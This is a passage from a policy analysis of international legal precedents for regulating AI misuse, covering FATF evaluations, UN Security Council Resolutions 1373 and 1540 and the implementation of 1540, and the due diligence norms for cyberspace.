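4. The country receives a separate rating for each Recommendation, from non-compliant to compliant, and for each outcome, from low to high effectiveness.
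5. Member governments discuss and adopt the report at a plenary meeting, and a further check for quality and consistency follows before publication. FATF (2026) adopted its reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 for publication that autumn. Latvia's report came out in February 2026, fifteen months after the visit.
6. The country gets a list of key actions with deadlines. It has three years to fix the main problems or face possible public listing.

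In court, Ukraine had to prove that Russia had failed to comply, but under FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* a country counts as compliant only if it can prove this to the other members. This helps the reviewers considerably when the government under review holds most of the evidence.

FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", and other countries should apply extra checks to transactions with them. Bulgaria promised reforms in October 2023. In June 2026 FATF decided that Bulgaria had substantially completed its plan and that a visit should verify this before the country could leave the grey list.

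Political disputes still affect the system. FATF suspended Russia's membership after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension was still in force in October 2025 (FATF, 2025).

### Better laws and weaker results

FATF's 2022 review found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put the Recommendations into their laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Far fewer got good results. Of 120 countries assessed, 97 percent had only low or moderate ratings for how well private firms were preventing money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 10 percent had effective supervision. About half had adequate laws on who really owns companies, but only 9 percent applied them with substantial effect. FATF criticized a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

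Even the 76 percent figure may overstate governments' compliance. FATF's former executive secretary, Lewis (2022), in *Everything you need to know about the outcomes from a busy week*, called it "creative", because evaluations give each country 40 ratings and no overall mark. Only the Cayman Islands, Macau, Malta and Uruguay were compliant or largely compliant on all 40. Malta was on the grey list at the time, despite its full set of laws.

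Later figures show much the same gap. NGM's summary of the 2024–25 annual report puts technical compliance above 75 percent in every major area. Yet FATF (2025) found that 69 percent of the jurisdictions assessed (194, according to White & Case's *The evolving threat of terrorist financing*) had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing. Enforcement is difficult partly because lone attackers increasingly raise small sums from legal income and petty crime, which leaves little for a bank to notice. Someone misusing an AI model alone could be just as hard to notice.

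These percentages record other officials' judgements of how well a system works. They are useful, but they don't measure how many attacks the rules prevented.

FATF's own figures for 2024–25 offer some evidence that public listing changes what governments do. Five countries left the grey list after fixing particular weaknesses, 11 listed countries notably improved their investigations and prosecutions of money laundering, and 15 improved supervision and private firms' compliance. But FATF runs the list, and its figures include no comparison with similar countries that were never on it.

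Some independent evidence shows that listing puts real pressure on countries, at least to pass laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), by the political scientist Julia Morse, found that listing led international banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimated that a listed country's capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of its national output on average. There is less evidence that listing makes police and prosecutors more effective. The pressure also depends on banks, which have their own reasons to avoid a risky country, so a list of countries that police AI misuse badly might have no similar effect.

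### The objection from human rights

Resolution 1373 requires states to punish terrorist acts severely but never defines them, though the Council could have borrowed the definition in the 1999 Convention. The Council also left out the Convention's protections for suspects. The resolution mentions human rights only in connection with granting refugee status. Like the Convention, it asks states not to accept claims of political motivation as grounds for refusing extradition, but it omits the Convention's exception for people facing persecution. A government could therefore cite a binding UN duty while deciding for itself who the terrorists were.

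Some governments used broad terrorism laws against their critics. Ethiopia's 2009 law covered serious damage to property and disruption of public services, if the aim was to advance a political cause by coercing the government. Under that law, a court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison in 2012. Human Rights Watch reported that year that more than 140 countries had passed counterterrorism laws since September 2001, many of them with vague or sweeping definitions. Charities also complained that governments used the rules on terrorist financing to restrict groups they disliked. FATF now recommends proportionate measures that respect charities' legitimate work.

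Defenders of Resolution 1373 can reply that waiting for a definition of terrorism would have meant waiting indefinitely, since UN negotiations on a general terrorism treaty have continued for decades over this question. They can also point out that governments jailed journalists long before 2001 and have many other laws they can use to do so. That is true, but a UN mandate makes such a law easier to defend abroad. It is hard to say how much the resolution contributed to any particular law.

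The Council partly answered the objection. In 2003 it declared that measures against terrorism must comply with international law, including human rights law. Resolution 1566, adopted in October 2004 after the school siege in Beslan, Russia, described the acts that states should prevent and punish. These are offences under the existing terrorism treaties, committed with the intention to kill, cause serious injury or take hostages, and for the purpose of spreading terror or coercing a government or population. The UN's first special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism read this as requiring an act to meet all three conditions before a state calls it terrorism, which would exclude most protest and nearly all journalism.

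But the Council only called on states to act against such conduct and did not order them to limit their laws to it. By then many countries had legislated under Resolution 1373, and Ethiopia passed its much broader law five years later. A Council order to criminalise "dangerous uses of AI" would cause the same problem unless it defined that phrase from the start, because governments could apply it to a dissident's chatbot as easily as to a plan for a pathogen.

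## What Resolution 1540 requires, 2004

In April 2004, the Security Council again made law for every state, this time defining some of its terms. Resolution 1540 requires governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. It is probably the closest existing model for a use pledge, because it lists the private conduct that each state must outlaw.

### Treaties written for states

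Three treaties already dealt with these weapons: the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 on nuclear arms, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, Ahlström's study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that their main purpose was to stop weapons spreading from one state to another. The biological treaty required its members to prevent anyone from acquiring such weapons on their territory, but gave little detail. Only the chemical treaty clearly required members to pass criminal laws that applied to individuals.

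*Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Chatham House briefing paper by Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), quotes the nuclear powers' promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to transfer their weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". That would cover a government that gave terrorists a bomb, but it does little about an engineer who sells parts for profit. The promise did not bind India, Israel or Pakistan, which had not joined the treaty.

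A religious sect's nerve gas attack in Tokyo in 1995 had shown that private groups might use such weapons, but Ahlström says the subject did not reach the international agenda until after the attacks of September 2001. In 2003, governments exposed a private supply network led by Abdul Qadeer Khan. RFE/RL reported that Pakistan admitted that Khan, the father of its nuclear weapons programme, had been involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. One shipment of parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, was on its way from a factory in Malaysia to Libya in a German-owned ship. Private people could evidently supply weapons technology as well as buy it, even from countries with no weapons programme of their own.

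Amending the treaties would have been slow. UN talks on a separate treaty against nuclear terrorism took seven years, ending in April 2005, according to Datan's history of the resolution's drafting, *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005).

### What the paragraphs order

In UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), as in Resolution 1373, only the paragraphs that begin with "Decides" create binding duties.

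Paragraph 1 prohibits states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to obtain or use the weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström reads "support" to include money and useful goods as well as the weapons.

Paragraph 2 most resembles a use pledge. Every state must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to manufacture, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. Police can therefore arrest someone who has only begun to collect what they need for an attack. The paragraph mentions terrorist purposes "in particular", so a law that covers only terrorists is too narrow. The committee that monitors the resolution later told this to governments that had reported only anti-terrorism laws.

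A pledge on AI could copy most of this paragraph, but probably not the ban on possession, because open-weight models, unlike nerve gas shells, have ordinary private uses.

Under paragraph 3, states must control the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials" through:

- accounting for these items and securing them in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection;
- border controls and police work against smuggling and illegal brokering;
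- export controls, which extend to goods passing through the country, to the financing and transport of exports, and to the final user, with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

These controls apply to government stockpiles and licensed industry as well as to criminals. Ahlström thinks they could seem "totally unrealistic" to many developing countries, which lack the money and staff. The resolution invites richer states to help but doesn't oblige them to.

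Paragraph 4 creates a committee of all fifteen Council members, for up to two years, to report on how states carry out the resolution. The paragraph calls on each state to submit a first report within six months. The committee has no power to inspect. Governments disagreed about its purpose. Pakistan expected it only to collate reports, Russia wanted it to analyse them, and Britain hoped states would use it to compare their experience and find out who needed technical help.

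Paragraph 5 protects the existing treaties by providing that nothing in the resolution alters the rights and duties of their members.

### Three definitions in a footnote

The resolution's footnote defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State ...". The test is whether the actor has lawful authority for the particular activity, whatever its motive. A respectable company therefore becomes a non-state actor if it transports chemical weapons without the necessary permission, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out.

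Specialists disagree about whether the definition of a non-state actor covers Khan's network, which helped prompt the resolution. Ahlström treats the network as a clear example of a non-state actor working for money. Datan is unsure, because Khan's business appears to have been closely tied to the Pakistani state, which could then deny having authorised it. The word "lawful" may bring the network within the definition, since an official's secret approval is not obviously lawful authority. Outsiders would still have trouble proving who had approved what.

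The resolution defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that are "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or "included on national control lists", and that "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons or their means of delivery. Lawyers have since asked whether "technology" could include an AI model. The definition includes dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It matters mainly for paragraph 3, so the resolution requires states to control such goods but not to make private possession a crime.

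The footnote does not name the treaties, arrangements or national lists it refers to. The arrangements are informal groups of exporting countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, that agree on which goods to control. Pakistan objected that states outside these groups could not be made to accept their lists. South Africa warned that vague controls might affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, and said officials needed clear lists to know what they were controlling. The final text only calls on states to draw up their own lists.

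The third definition limits means of delivery to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry the weapons. Earlier drafts covered systems intended for that use. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst say the narrower wording protects legitimate trade in missiles and drones. Iran complained that the definition left out fighter aircraft.

### Laws that are "appropriate" and "effective"

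Paragraph 2 requires "appropriate effective laws", and the resolution gives no test for either adjective. Ahlström concludes that it is essentially up to each state to judge. The sponsors intended this freedom. France explained that the Council was setting goals and that states would choose the penalties, regulations and practical measures. Switzerland thought the phrase too imprecise for a binding duty.

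A state can therefore decide how long prison sentences should be and which agency enforces the law. The resolution also does not specify whether the law must apply to citizens abroad. *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (Gibson and Shirazyan, 2012) examined summaries of 179 countries' laws and found that only 51 reported applying any of them to conduct outside their territory. Of those, 50 did so for chemical weapons and 43 for nuclear weapons. A chemist who moves to a country with a weak law may thus escape punishment in both countries, even though each government believes its own law is appropriate.

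But every state must adopt a law. This is an obligation of result, so a country without one is in breach even if nobody there has ever tried to build a weapon. The monitoring committee rejected the excuse that a country has no sensitive goods to control. According to Ahlström, the committee called the resolution a "direct and binding requirement" for all states and warned that countries without controls could become "proliferation pathways" (routes for smugglers).

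The resolution sets no deadline for the laws. States could use their first reports to describe steps they only intended to take, and the United States and Britain told the Council that they did not expect every country to have finished by the time of those reports. It is therefore easier to show that a law is missing than that it is late. The resolution also contains no penalties for states that fail to comply.

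### The drafting, from October 2003 to April 2004

US President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2003. The United States worked on early versions with the United Kingdom, then with the other three permanent members of the Security Council (China, France and Russia). A first draft circulated among the five in October. Datan says the talks were officially closed, but information leaked and campaign groups obtained early drafts.

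The December drafts called on states to cooperate to prevent, "and if necessary interdict", shipments that would help spread the weapons. This resembled the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort to stop suspicious cargoes at sea, in the air and on land. China was the last permanent member to accept the resolution, and did so only after the others removed the word "interdict". In December the drafters also strengthened the text by invoking Chapter VII of the UN Charter for two paragraphs, and by January they had extended this to all the operative paragraphs.

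The ten elected members of the Council did not formally join the negotiations until March 2004. Six countries, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, asked for a public debate, which took place on 22 April. More than thirty states from outside the Council spoke. Almost every speaker agreed that terrorists must not get these weapons, but many objected to how the Council proposed to stop them.

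### "Who will monitor the monitors?"

The morning record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) includes sharp criticism from countries that supported the resolution's aim. Pakistan asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe laws to member states, and said that a body in which five nuclear powers hold a veto was a poor choice to oversee nuclear matters. India feared that the Council was taking power from the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Indonesia said that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily.

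Algeria's ambassador said the UN Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the world, but that the danger and the gap in existing treaties justified an exception, which a new treaty should soon replace. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national legislatures. It also saw no need to invoke Chapter VII, because Article 25 of the Charter already obliges states to carry out the Council's decisions.

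At the afternoon session of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Egypt also denied that the Council had legislative authority. Mexico worried about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda", which would describe AI today. Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, asked the Council not to rush.

Many of these countries also complained that the draft left out disarmament. They argued that abolishing nuclear weapons was the surest way to keep them from terrorists, and that the five permanent members were telling everyone else to tighten controls while keeping their own arsenals. The sponsors replied that disarmament belonged in other forums and that adding it would risk deadlock. This reply was reasonable because the resolution concerned private persons, but it did little to answer the complaint that the countries writing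 the rules had left out the duty they found least convenient.

Supporters of using the Council argued mainly that it would be faster than negotiating a treaty. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said negotiations could take years, and Britain warned that they might never succeed. Spain accepted the critics' description, saying that "the Council is legislating for the entire international community", and therefore preferred to adopt the text by consensus.

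The use of Chapter VII raised a separate fear, because the Council can use it to authorise military force. Britain and the United States had recently relied on a disputed reading of an earlier resolution to justify invading Iraq, so their assurances needed to be explicit. Britain told the Council that the draft did not authorise enforcement action against any state, which would need a new decision. The United States said the text was "not about enforcement". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst agree that the resolution does not authorise force, because it lacks the language the Council commonly uses to do so.

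The critics won some changes before and after the debate, but not the ones that would have altered who was making the law.

| What states wanted | What the final text contains |
|---|---|
| No permission to stop ships (China and others) | A non-binding call for "cooperative action" consistent with international law |
| No duties from treaties they had not joined (India and Pakistan) | References to treaty duties limited to the states that are parties |
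| No judgement of past conduct (Pakistan) | The word "henceforth" in the preamble |
| More time for the committee (Canada, Germany and others) | Up to two years, instead of six months |
| Emphasis on disarmament (many states) | Two references in the preamble and none in the operative paragraphs |
| Chapter VII for the first three paragraphs at most (Brazil and Algeria) | Chapter VII for the whole resolution |
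| A call for a treaty negotiated by all states (Algeria) | No such call |

Datan suspects that the sponsors left disarmament out of the early drafts so they could concede it later. The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April by fifteen votes to none. Pakistan voted in favour, then said at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) that "the Security Council cannot legislate for the world". It held that the resolution left specific legislation to each state, and said it would accept no inspection of its nuclear sites.

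### Whether the Council exceeded its powers

According to Marschik's *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2005), the Council's binding measures all responded to particular conflicts until 2001. Some lawyers think Chapter VII allows only measures of that kind. Resolution 1373 then broke with that practice, but the Council took much of its text from a treaty that states had negotiated. Resolution 1540 was not based on such a treaty, and Datan considers it less legitimate for that reason.

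Ahlström attributes the limit to the Council's past practice, not to the Charter. Under Article 39, the Council can identify "any threat to the peace", and the threat need not come from a particular place. Article 41 gives only examples of the measures short of force that the Council can order. Ahlström therefore concludes that the resolution was not clearly beyond the Council's powers. One remaining difficulty is that the Charter gives the Council only an advisory role in regulating armaments generally.

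*Legislator of Last Resort* (2007), an Opinio Juris summary of a symposium paper, offers a narrower defence. It accepts Security Council legislation on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because the subject is carefully limited and closely tied to peace and security. A resolution against AI-assisted pathogens might meet that standard, but one against AI misuse in general almost certainly would not.

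Lawyers dispute whether any court can overrule the Council. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst think its resolutions must be treated as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up the question. The last check is political. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2006), a report from IILJ, a New York University institute, observes that governments can ignore a decision that stretches the Council's powers implausibly far. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst think the test of this kind of lawmaking is whether states generally keep accepting it as binding and carry it out.

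## How states have carried out Resolution 1540, 2004 to 2026

Some governments had accused the Security Council of overreach, but their criticism had waned by January 2010, according to Security Council Report (2010), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The Council has kept renewing the mandate of the resolution's monitoring committee, usually known as the 1540 Committee, and it now runs until 30 November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022).

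States have been much slower to pass the laws than to accept the duty to pass them. Eighteen years after the resolution, the committee found only a little over half of the measures it looks for worldwide. That figure covers only measures on paper. It is much harder to find out whether police and prosecutors use the laws, and the committee has little power to ask.

### From national reports to the matrix

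States' first reports were due in October 2004. Nearly 160 states had reported by the 1540 Committee's first comprehensive review in 2009, according to its chairman's speech to the Security Council, *Briefing by Ambassador Claude Heller* (Heller, 2010). The committee counted 168 in its *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) and 176 out of 193 in its *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016). Of the 17 countries that had still not reported in 2016, 13 were in Africa. According to the United Nations, Mozambique sent its first report during one of the later reviews, more than ten years after the deadline.

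Many governments reported once and then stopped. The committee had received 430 reports by April 2016, but 331 of them dated from 2004 to 2008, and 63 states had sent only one. In April 2010 the chairman invited the 28 countries that had never reported to an informal meeting, and 12 came. Some of the gap in reporting is due to overload, since a small foreign ministry may have to answer overlapping questions from several treaty bodies and UN committees.

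The committee keeps a matrix for each country, a table with a field for every measure the country might have taken. In 2016, 332 fields covered the binding duties in paragraphs 2 and 3 of the resolution. One field records whether the law forbids non-state actors to make biological weapons, and another whether there is a penalty for doing so. Other fields cover border checks, export licences, lists of controlled goods and the physical protection of dangerous materials.

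A group of up to nine experts drafts each state's matrix from its national reports and, increasingly, from published laws and information governments have given other international bodies. Diplomats on the committee review the drafts, each state can comment on its own, and the committee approves the final version. It then posts the matrix online if the state consents, according to the International Peace Institute (2012). The experts also prepared matrices for countries that had never reported, hoping that officials would find it easier to correct a draft than to start from nothing.

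### What a filled field proves

A filled field shows that the experts found a relevant measure, usually a legal text. In an essay for the resolution's twentieth anniversary, the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, pointed out that the committee's headline percentage only counts filled fields and does not measure how thorough the laws are or how well they work. The matrix's "enforcement" fields record penalties and similar provisions, so a country can fill them all without having made any arrests.

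Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Some of the measures that the experts added between 2010 and 2016 came from older laws they had previously missed. Other measures disappeared from the record. The number of states with recorded laws on accounting for dangerous biological materials in production and use fell from about 62 in 2011 to 52 in 2016, and the 1540 Committee attributed the decline in this area to a stricter reading of the laws. In the 2011 matrices, 95 states were recorded as having penalties for private possession of nuclear weapons but only 80 as having a ban on it, although a penalty normally implies a ban.

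The experts sometimes counted laws generously, as they did with financing. By 2016 they had recorded laws against financing biological weapons in 161 states, but very few countries had written a law for that purpose. The experts mostly counted terrorist financing laws that, according to a background paper by the 1540 Committee (2016), "could possibly cover weapons of mass destruction". Such laws generally require terrorist intent, so they may not cover brokers who work for profit, as Khan's network did.

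The count can also be unfair to countries with little to control. A country without nuclear material gets a lower score if it has no rules for guarding such material. One of the UN's regional groups had about 500 civil nuclear facilities in 2016 and another had four, and the groups that used less nuclear energy had fewer of these rules. The committee thought it might be useful to allow for such differences, but it didn't want to exempt any country completely and leave routes open to smugglers.

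### More bans than controls

By 2011 at least 140 states had laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, compared with 65 in 2006. In the 2009 review, measures were fewest on biological weapons, means of delivery, control lists, access to related materials, and financing. By 2016 the experts had found 30,632 of 64,076 possible measures across all countries, or 48 percent, about 7 percentage points more than in 2011. In the 2022 review the figure was 56 percent.

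The 1540 Committee described the 2022 result as a rise of about 6 points since 2016, which does not quite match the earlier figure of 48 percent. This is probably because the matrix used to record states' measures changed. In late 2016 the committee was planning a shorter version with fewer measures, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

The 2016 review has the most useful breakdown. These are the shares of possible measures that the experts found in that year:

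| Duty | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit private weapons activity | 61% | 74% | 62% | 66% |
| Account for and secure materials | 53% | 40% | 27% | 42% |
| Control borders and exports | 44% | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| All measures | 51% | 50% | 42% | 48% |

States were most likely to have laws where a treaty already required them. Chemical bans, many of which the Chemical Weapons Convention already required, were the most common. In the nuclear field, 179 states had rules on accounting for material in production, mainly because their agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency required them, but only 108 had penalties for breaking those rules. Fewer binding international rules cover the security of biological materials, and only 50 states had laws on protecting them physically. Bans on nuclear means of delivery were the least common, with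 laws in 41 states, because neither the nuclear treaties nor the terrorism treaties cover means of delivery.

A use pledge for AI models would have no such treaty behind it. Its drafters would probably have to supply template laws as well, because many legislatures would otherwise copy their existing laws on terrorism or computer crime and leave gaps between the two.

In 2016, more states prohibited private manufacture of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons than had penalties for it. For nuclear weapons, 146 states had a prohibition and 117 had a penalty. The figures were 161 and 142 for chemical weapons, and 129 and 105 for biological weapons. One reason may be that some constitutions turn treaties directly into national law. A treaty can then be enough to prohibit manufacture, but it does not usually set prison sentences.

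Results varied more by region than by type of weapon. The experts had found 28 percent of possible measures in African countries and 85 percent in Western Europe and similar countries elsewhere. The gap was narrowing slightly. States that had scored low in 2011 gained about 12 points on average over the next five years, while those that had scored high gained about 4, partly because they had less left to do.

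### Malaysia's six years

A factory in Malaysia had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, and the company said it had not known what they were for. Malaysia sent its first report to the committee in 2004 and passed a law on chemical weapons in 2005, but it took until 2010 to pass a general law on sensitive exports. That law, the Strategic Trade Act, controls the export, transit and brokering of goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

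That is the sequence the resolution's sponsors wanted, but it is hard to say how much the resolution contributed. Malaysia's lower house approved the bill in April 2010, shortly before the prime minister went to Washington for a summit on nuclear security. The Khan affair had embarrassed the country, and the United States wanted better export controls. The resolution gave Malaysia a legal duty and an outline of what the law should cover, but much of the pressure probably came from other governments.

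Many countries had much more left to do. Some start by writing a voluntary action plan, which lists the laws they intend to pass and for which the responsible ministries must agree on who will do what. According to the 1540 Committee, Botswana and Mongolia were drafting theirs around the time of the 2022 review.

### Visits by invitation and help on request

The committee has no power to inspect countries, does not rate them as the Financial Action Task Force does, and has no procedure for declaring one in breach. In a draft resolution at the end of the 2016 review, the UN Security Council (2016) recalled that member states must inform it immediately of any violation of Resolution 1540, so an accusation would normally have to come from another government.

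The experts have even less freedom. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, they have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, and they may not tell a particular state how best to carry out the resolution. The resolution's requirements all officially have equal weight. A poor country with 200 empty fields therefore gets no official advice on which matter most, and tends to start with whatever it already cares about or can get help with.

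Results are better when a government invites the committee to visit. The first visit was in 2011, and there had been 21 by April 2016. Officials from different ministries met the experts to discuss gaps in the country's laws and possible amendments. Some visits led directly to a first report or an action plan. Countries can also review each other, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did in 2017, but this is uncommon.

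A country that lacks money or skills can ask the committee to find a donor. By 2016, 59 states and two regional organisations had done so. Only 14 of the states had asked since the previous review. Their requests received 45 offers or other positive replies, about three per state, but a positive reply does not guarantee help such as customs training. The chair of the 1540 Committee (2016) admitted that the results of this matchmaking were not as good as they should be. The UN's trust fund mostly paid for meetings and visits and could not support more specific projects that needed equipment and training.

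Part of the problem was that the committee lacked information. Its experts kept hearing of aid programmes already under way in countries that had asked for help, but in most cases nobody had officially told the committee about them. In April 2016 the African Union and the committee held a conference in Addis Ababa to bring together states seeking help and those offering it, and 12 of the 16 African states with requests attended. In 2024 the Stimson Center found that states still had difficulty getting help through the committee and that efforts to reform the process had stalled.

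### A committee without a chair in 2026

All the Security Council's members sit on the committee, so their disagreements carry over into it. In 2016 they argued over whether to give it stronger administrative support. One proposal would have merged the experts' work with that of the UN's disarmament office in a new directorate, but it had little support, according to Security Council Report's *Open Debate and Adoption of Resolution on the 1540 Comprehensive Review* (2016). The review's recommendations were fairly general because every member had to accept them. States have continued to disagree about what the experts should do and how independent they should be.

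The committee's annual routine began to break down in late 2025. The chairs of the Council's three committees on terrorism and related matters had usually given a joint briefing as well as individual ones, but in November 2025 they gave only individual briefings, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing from the Chairs of the Counter-Terrorism-Related Committees* (2025).

In mid-March 2026 the 1540 Committee had no chair because Security Council members were still negotiating the appointment, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, gave the annual briefing on 16 March in the chair's place, according to the UN disarmament office's newsletter, *1540er* (2026). Britain asked the Council to appoint chairs quickly and prepare for the next comprehensive review, due in 2027, in the government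 statement *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026).

States remain bound by the resolution even if the committee goes a few months without a chair, but the gap matters for the 2027 review, which would be the obvious occasion to update the matrix. During the previous review, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, urged the committee to look at emerging technologies that could "lower the barrier for non-state actors", as quoted in Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022). The committee has recognised that the matrix needs to adapt, but given its trouble choosing a chair, it may also find it difficult to agree on new fields.

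### Whether the resolution has stopped anyone

The number of laws has clearly risen. In 2011, 105 states had a recorded ban on private use of nuclear weapons, and by 2016, 151 did. Some of the recorded increase comes from old laws that the experts found late, but these are unlikely to explain all of it.

The committee's influence is less certain, because treaties, donors and the Financial Action Task Force were pushing many of the same countries in the same direction. The best evidence for its influence comes from Africa, where the share of required prohibitions in place rose by 19 percentage points between 2011 and 2016, the largest gain of any region. The committee was working much more closely with African governments and the African Union during that period, so it plausibly contributed to the rise, but the evidence is only a correlation in the committee's own data.

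There is much less evidence about enforcement. The reviews count laws, penalties, reports, visits and requests for help, but not investigations or convictions. This record shows few prosecutions. That could be because the laws deter people, hardly anyone tries to build such weapons, or the police are not looking, and the matrix cannot show which.

Attacks are too rare to show whether the resolution has worked. The committee's 2016 background paper noted that improvised chemical weapons had been used in the Middle East, where Islamic State then held large areas of territory. Another statute would have made little difference there, since the government could not send police to enforce it. Elsewhere, nobody knows how many plots would have succeeded without the resolution, and private groups had made very few attacks with these weapons even before 2004.

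Defenders of the resolution can reasonably say that it is too much to expect it to prevent attacks directly. It at least gives every country, including those that would never have joined a treaty on the subject, a legal duty to close the gaps that Khan's suppliers used. It also makes officials talk to each other, because a foreign ministry writing a report has to ask the customs service, the health ministry and the nuclear regulator what they do. The Stimson Center counts this coordination as an important side benefit.

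The committee has also asked each government to name a point of contact, an official whom the experts and other states can call. By 2020, 123 states had done so. These contacts could be the most practical part of the system in an emergency, but only 34 of the 105 reached by a survey replied. Many of those who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unsure of their role.

Some critics think the resolution asks for too little. The Stimson Center cites a 2021 commentary from RUSI, a British research institute, about the lawyers, accountants and other professionals who help North Korea trade in sensitive goods. Many countries do not regulate these professionals to prevent this trade. But the more common complaint is that countries cannot do what the resolution already requires. In June 2026 UNODA was still reporting uneven capacities and limited access to technical help, particularly in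 developing countries.

### What Stimson would copy for cyberspace

The Stimson Center studied the committee's record to find lessons for holding states to their commitments on cyberattacks. It thinks the matrix helped a great deal, because it turned a dense legal text into a list of tasks for officials. States have agreed on broad norms for cyberspace, but not fully on what a government must do to show it is following them.

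Stimson's other recommendations mostly aim to make compliance worthwhile. It says donors should pay for compliance and link it to benefits poor countries already want, such as faster customs clearance. Regional coordinators can keep working with governments when a Security Council member blocks progress in New York. Stimson also wants states to discuss consequences for those that don't comply, which Resolution 1540 doesn't specify.

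These lessons apply best to governments that are willing but short of staff. Resolution 1540 can depend on persuasion because almost no government wants private groups on its territory to have nerve gas, and the few that might help such groups would not report it. But some governments find private hackers useful, or at least see little reason to arrest them while their victims are abroad. Such a country might well have an excellent law against hacking, and a matrix would list that law without showing whether the government enforced it.

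## States argue over a duty to stop cyberattacks from their territory, 2013 to 2026

Cyberattacks are the closest existing parallel to the misuse of open-weight models. Attackers use software on private machines, their victims are often abroad, and usually only the government of the country they work from can arrest them. In 2000 the UN General Assembly urged states to ensure that their laws and practice "eliminate safe havens" for people who criminally misuse information technology, according to CCDCOE. States have since agreed on more precise wording, but not on whether it is legally binding.

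### A voluntary norm

Much of the wording comes from groups of governmental experts, small UN committees that are appointed by states and report by consensus. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, explain that the 2013 group was the first to recognise explicitly that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). The group also recorded some expectations about due diligence.

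The 2015 group drew up 11 voluntary norms. The third is that states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used" for cyber operations that amount to "internationally wrongful acts". According to UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023), this norm derives from the due diligence principle. The norm closely follows the Corfu Channel judgment, but the experts wrote "should" where the judges had described an obligation.

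A later group explained what the norm expects in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). Its 25 members included experts from China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described roughly this procedure:

1. The state under attack notifies the state from which the attack seems to come.
2. The notified state acknowledges the message, without necessarily accepting what it alleges, and makes every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act took place.
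3. It takes reasonable steps within its capacity to investigate the activity and end it.
4. If it can't do this alone, it may ask other states or private companies for help.

The experts did not expect any state to monitor all ICT activity on its territory. They added that a state is not responsible for an attack merely because the attack came from its territory or because it was notified of the attack.

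Notifying a government makes it easier to prove what that government knew, which was the hardest part of the older cases. Britain had to show what Albanian lookouts could have seen and heard, whereas a government that has received a detailed warning can hardly claim ignorance. But the notification procedure has no deadlines, and an attack on a hospital may be over before the other government has read the warning.

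Three other norms from the 2015 list concern private attackers. States should consider how best to cooperate in prosecuting criminal and terrorist use of ICTs. They should respond to appropriate requests to curb attacks from their territory on another state's critical infrastructure, in which the 2021 group included health care. They should also seek to prevent the spread of "malicious ICT tools and techniques", a phrase that legislators might interpret broadly enough to cover an AI model.

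The third norm's wording leaves a gap because international law mostly binds states. A teenager who breaks into a hospital's network commits a crime but not, strictly speaking, an internationally wrongful act. The 2021 group still wrote that states should not permit a "non-State actor" to commit internationally wrongful acts.

### The Tallinn Manual's two rules

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017 deals with this more directly. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It sets out their view of existing law and binds no government.

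Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or computer infrastructure under its government's control, to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all measures feasible in the circumstances to stop such operations. CCDCOE, citing the Manual, says a private hacker's operation can trigger the duty if its consequences are serious enough, although private people do not generally violate international law themselves.

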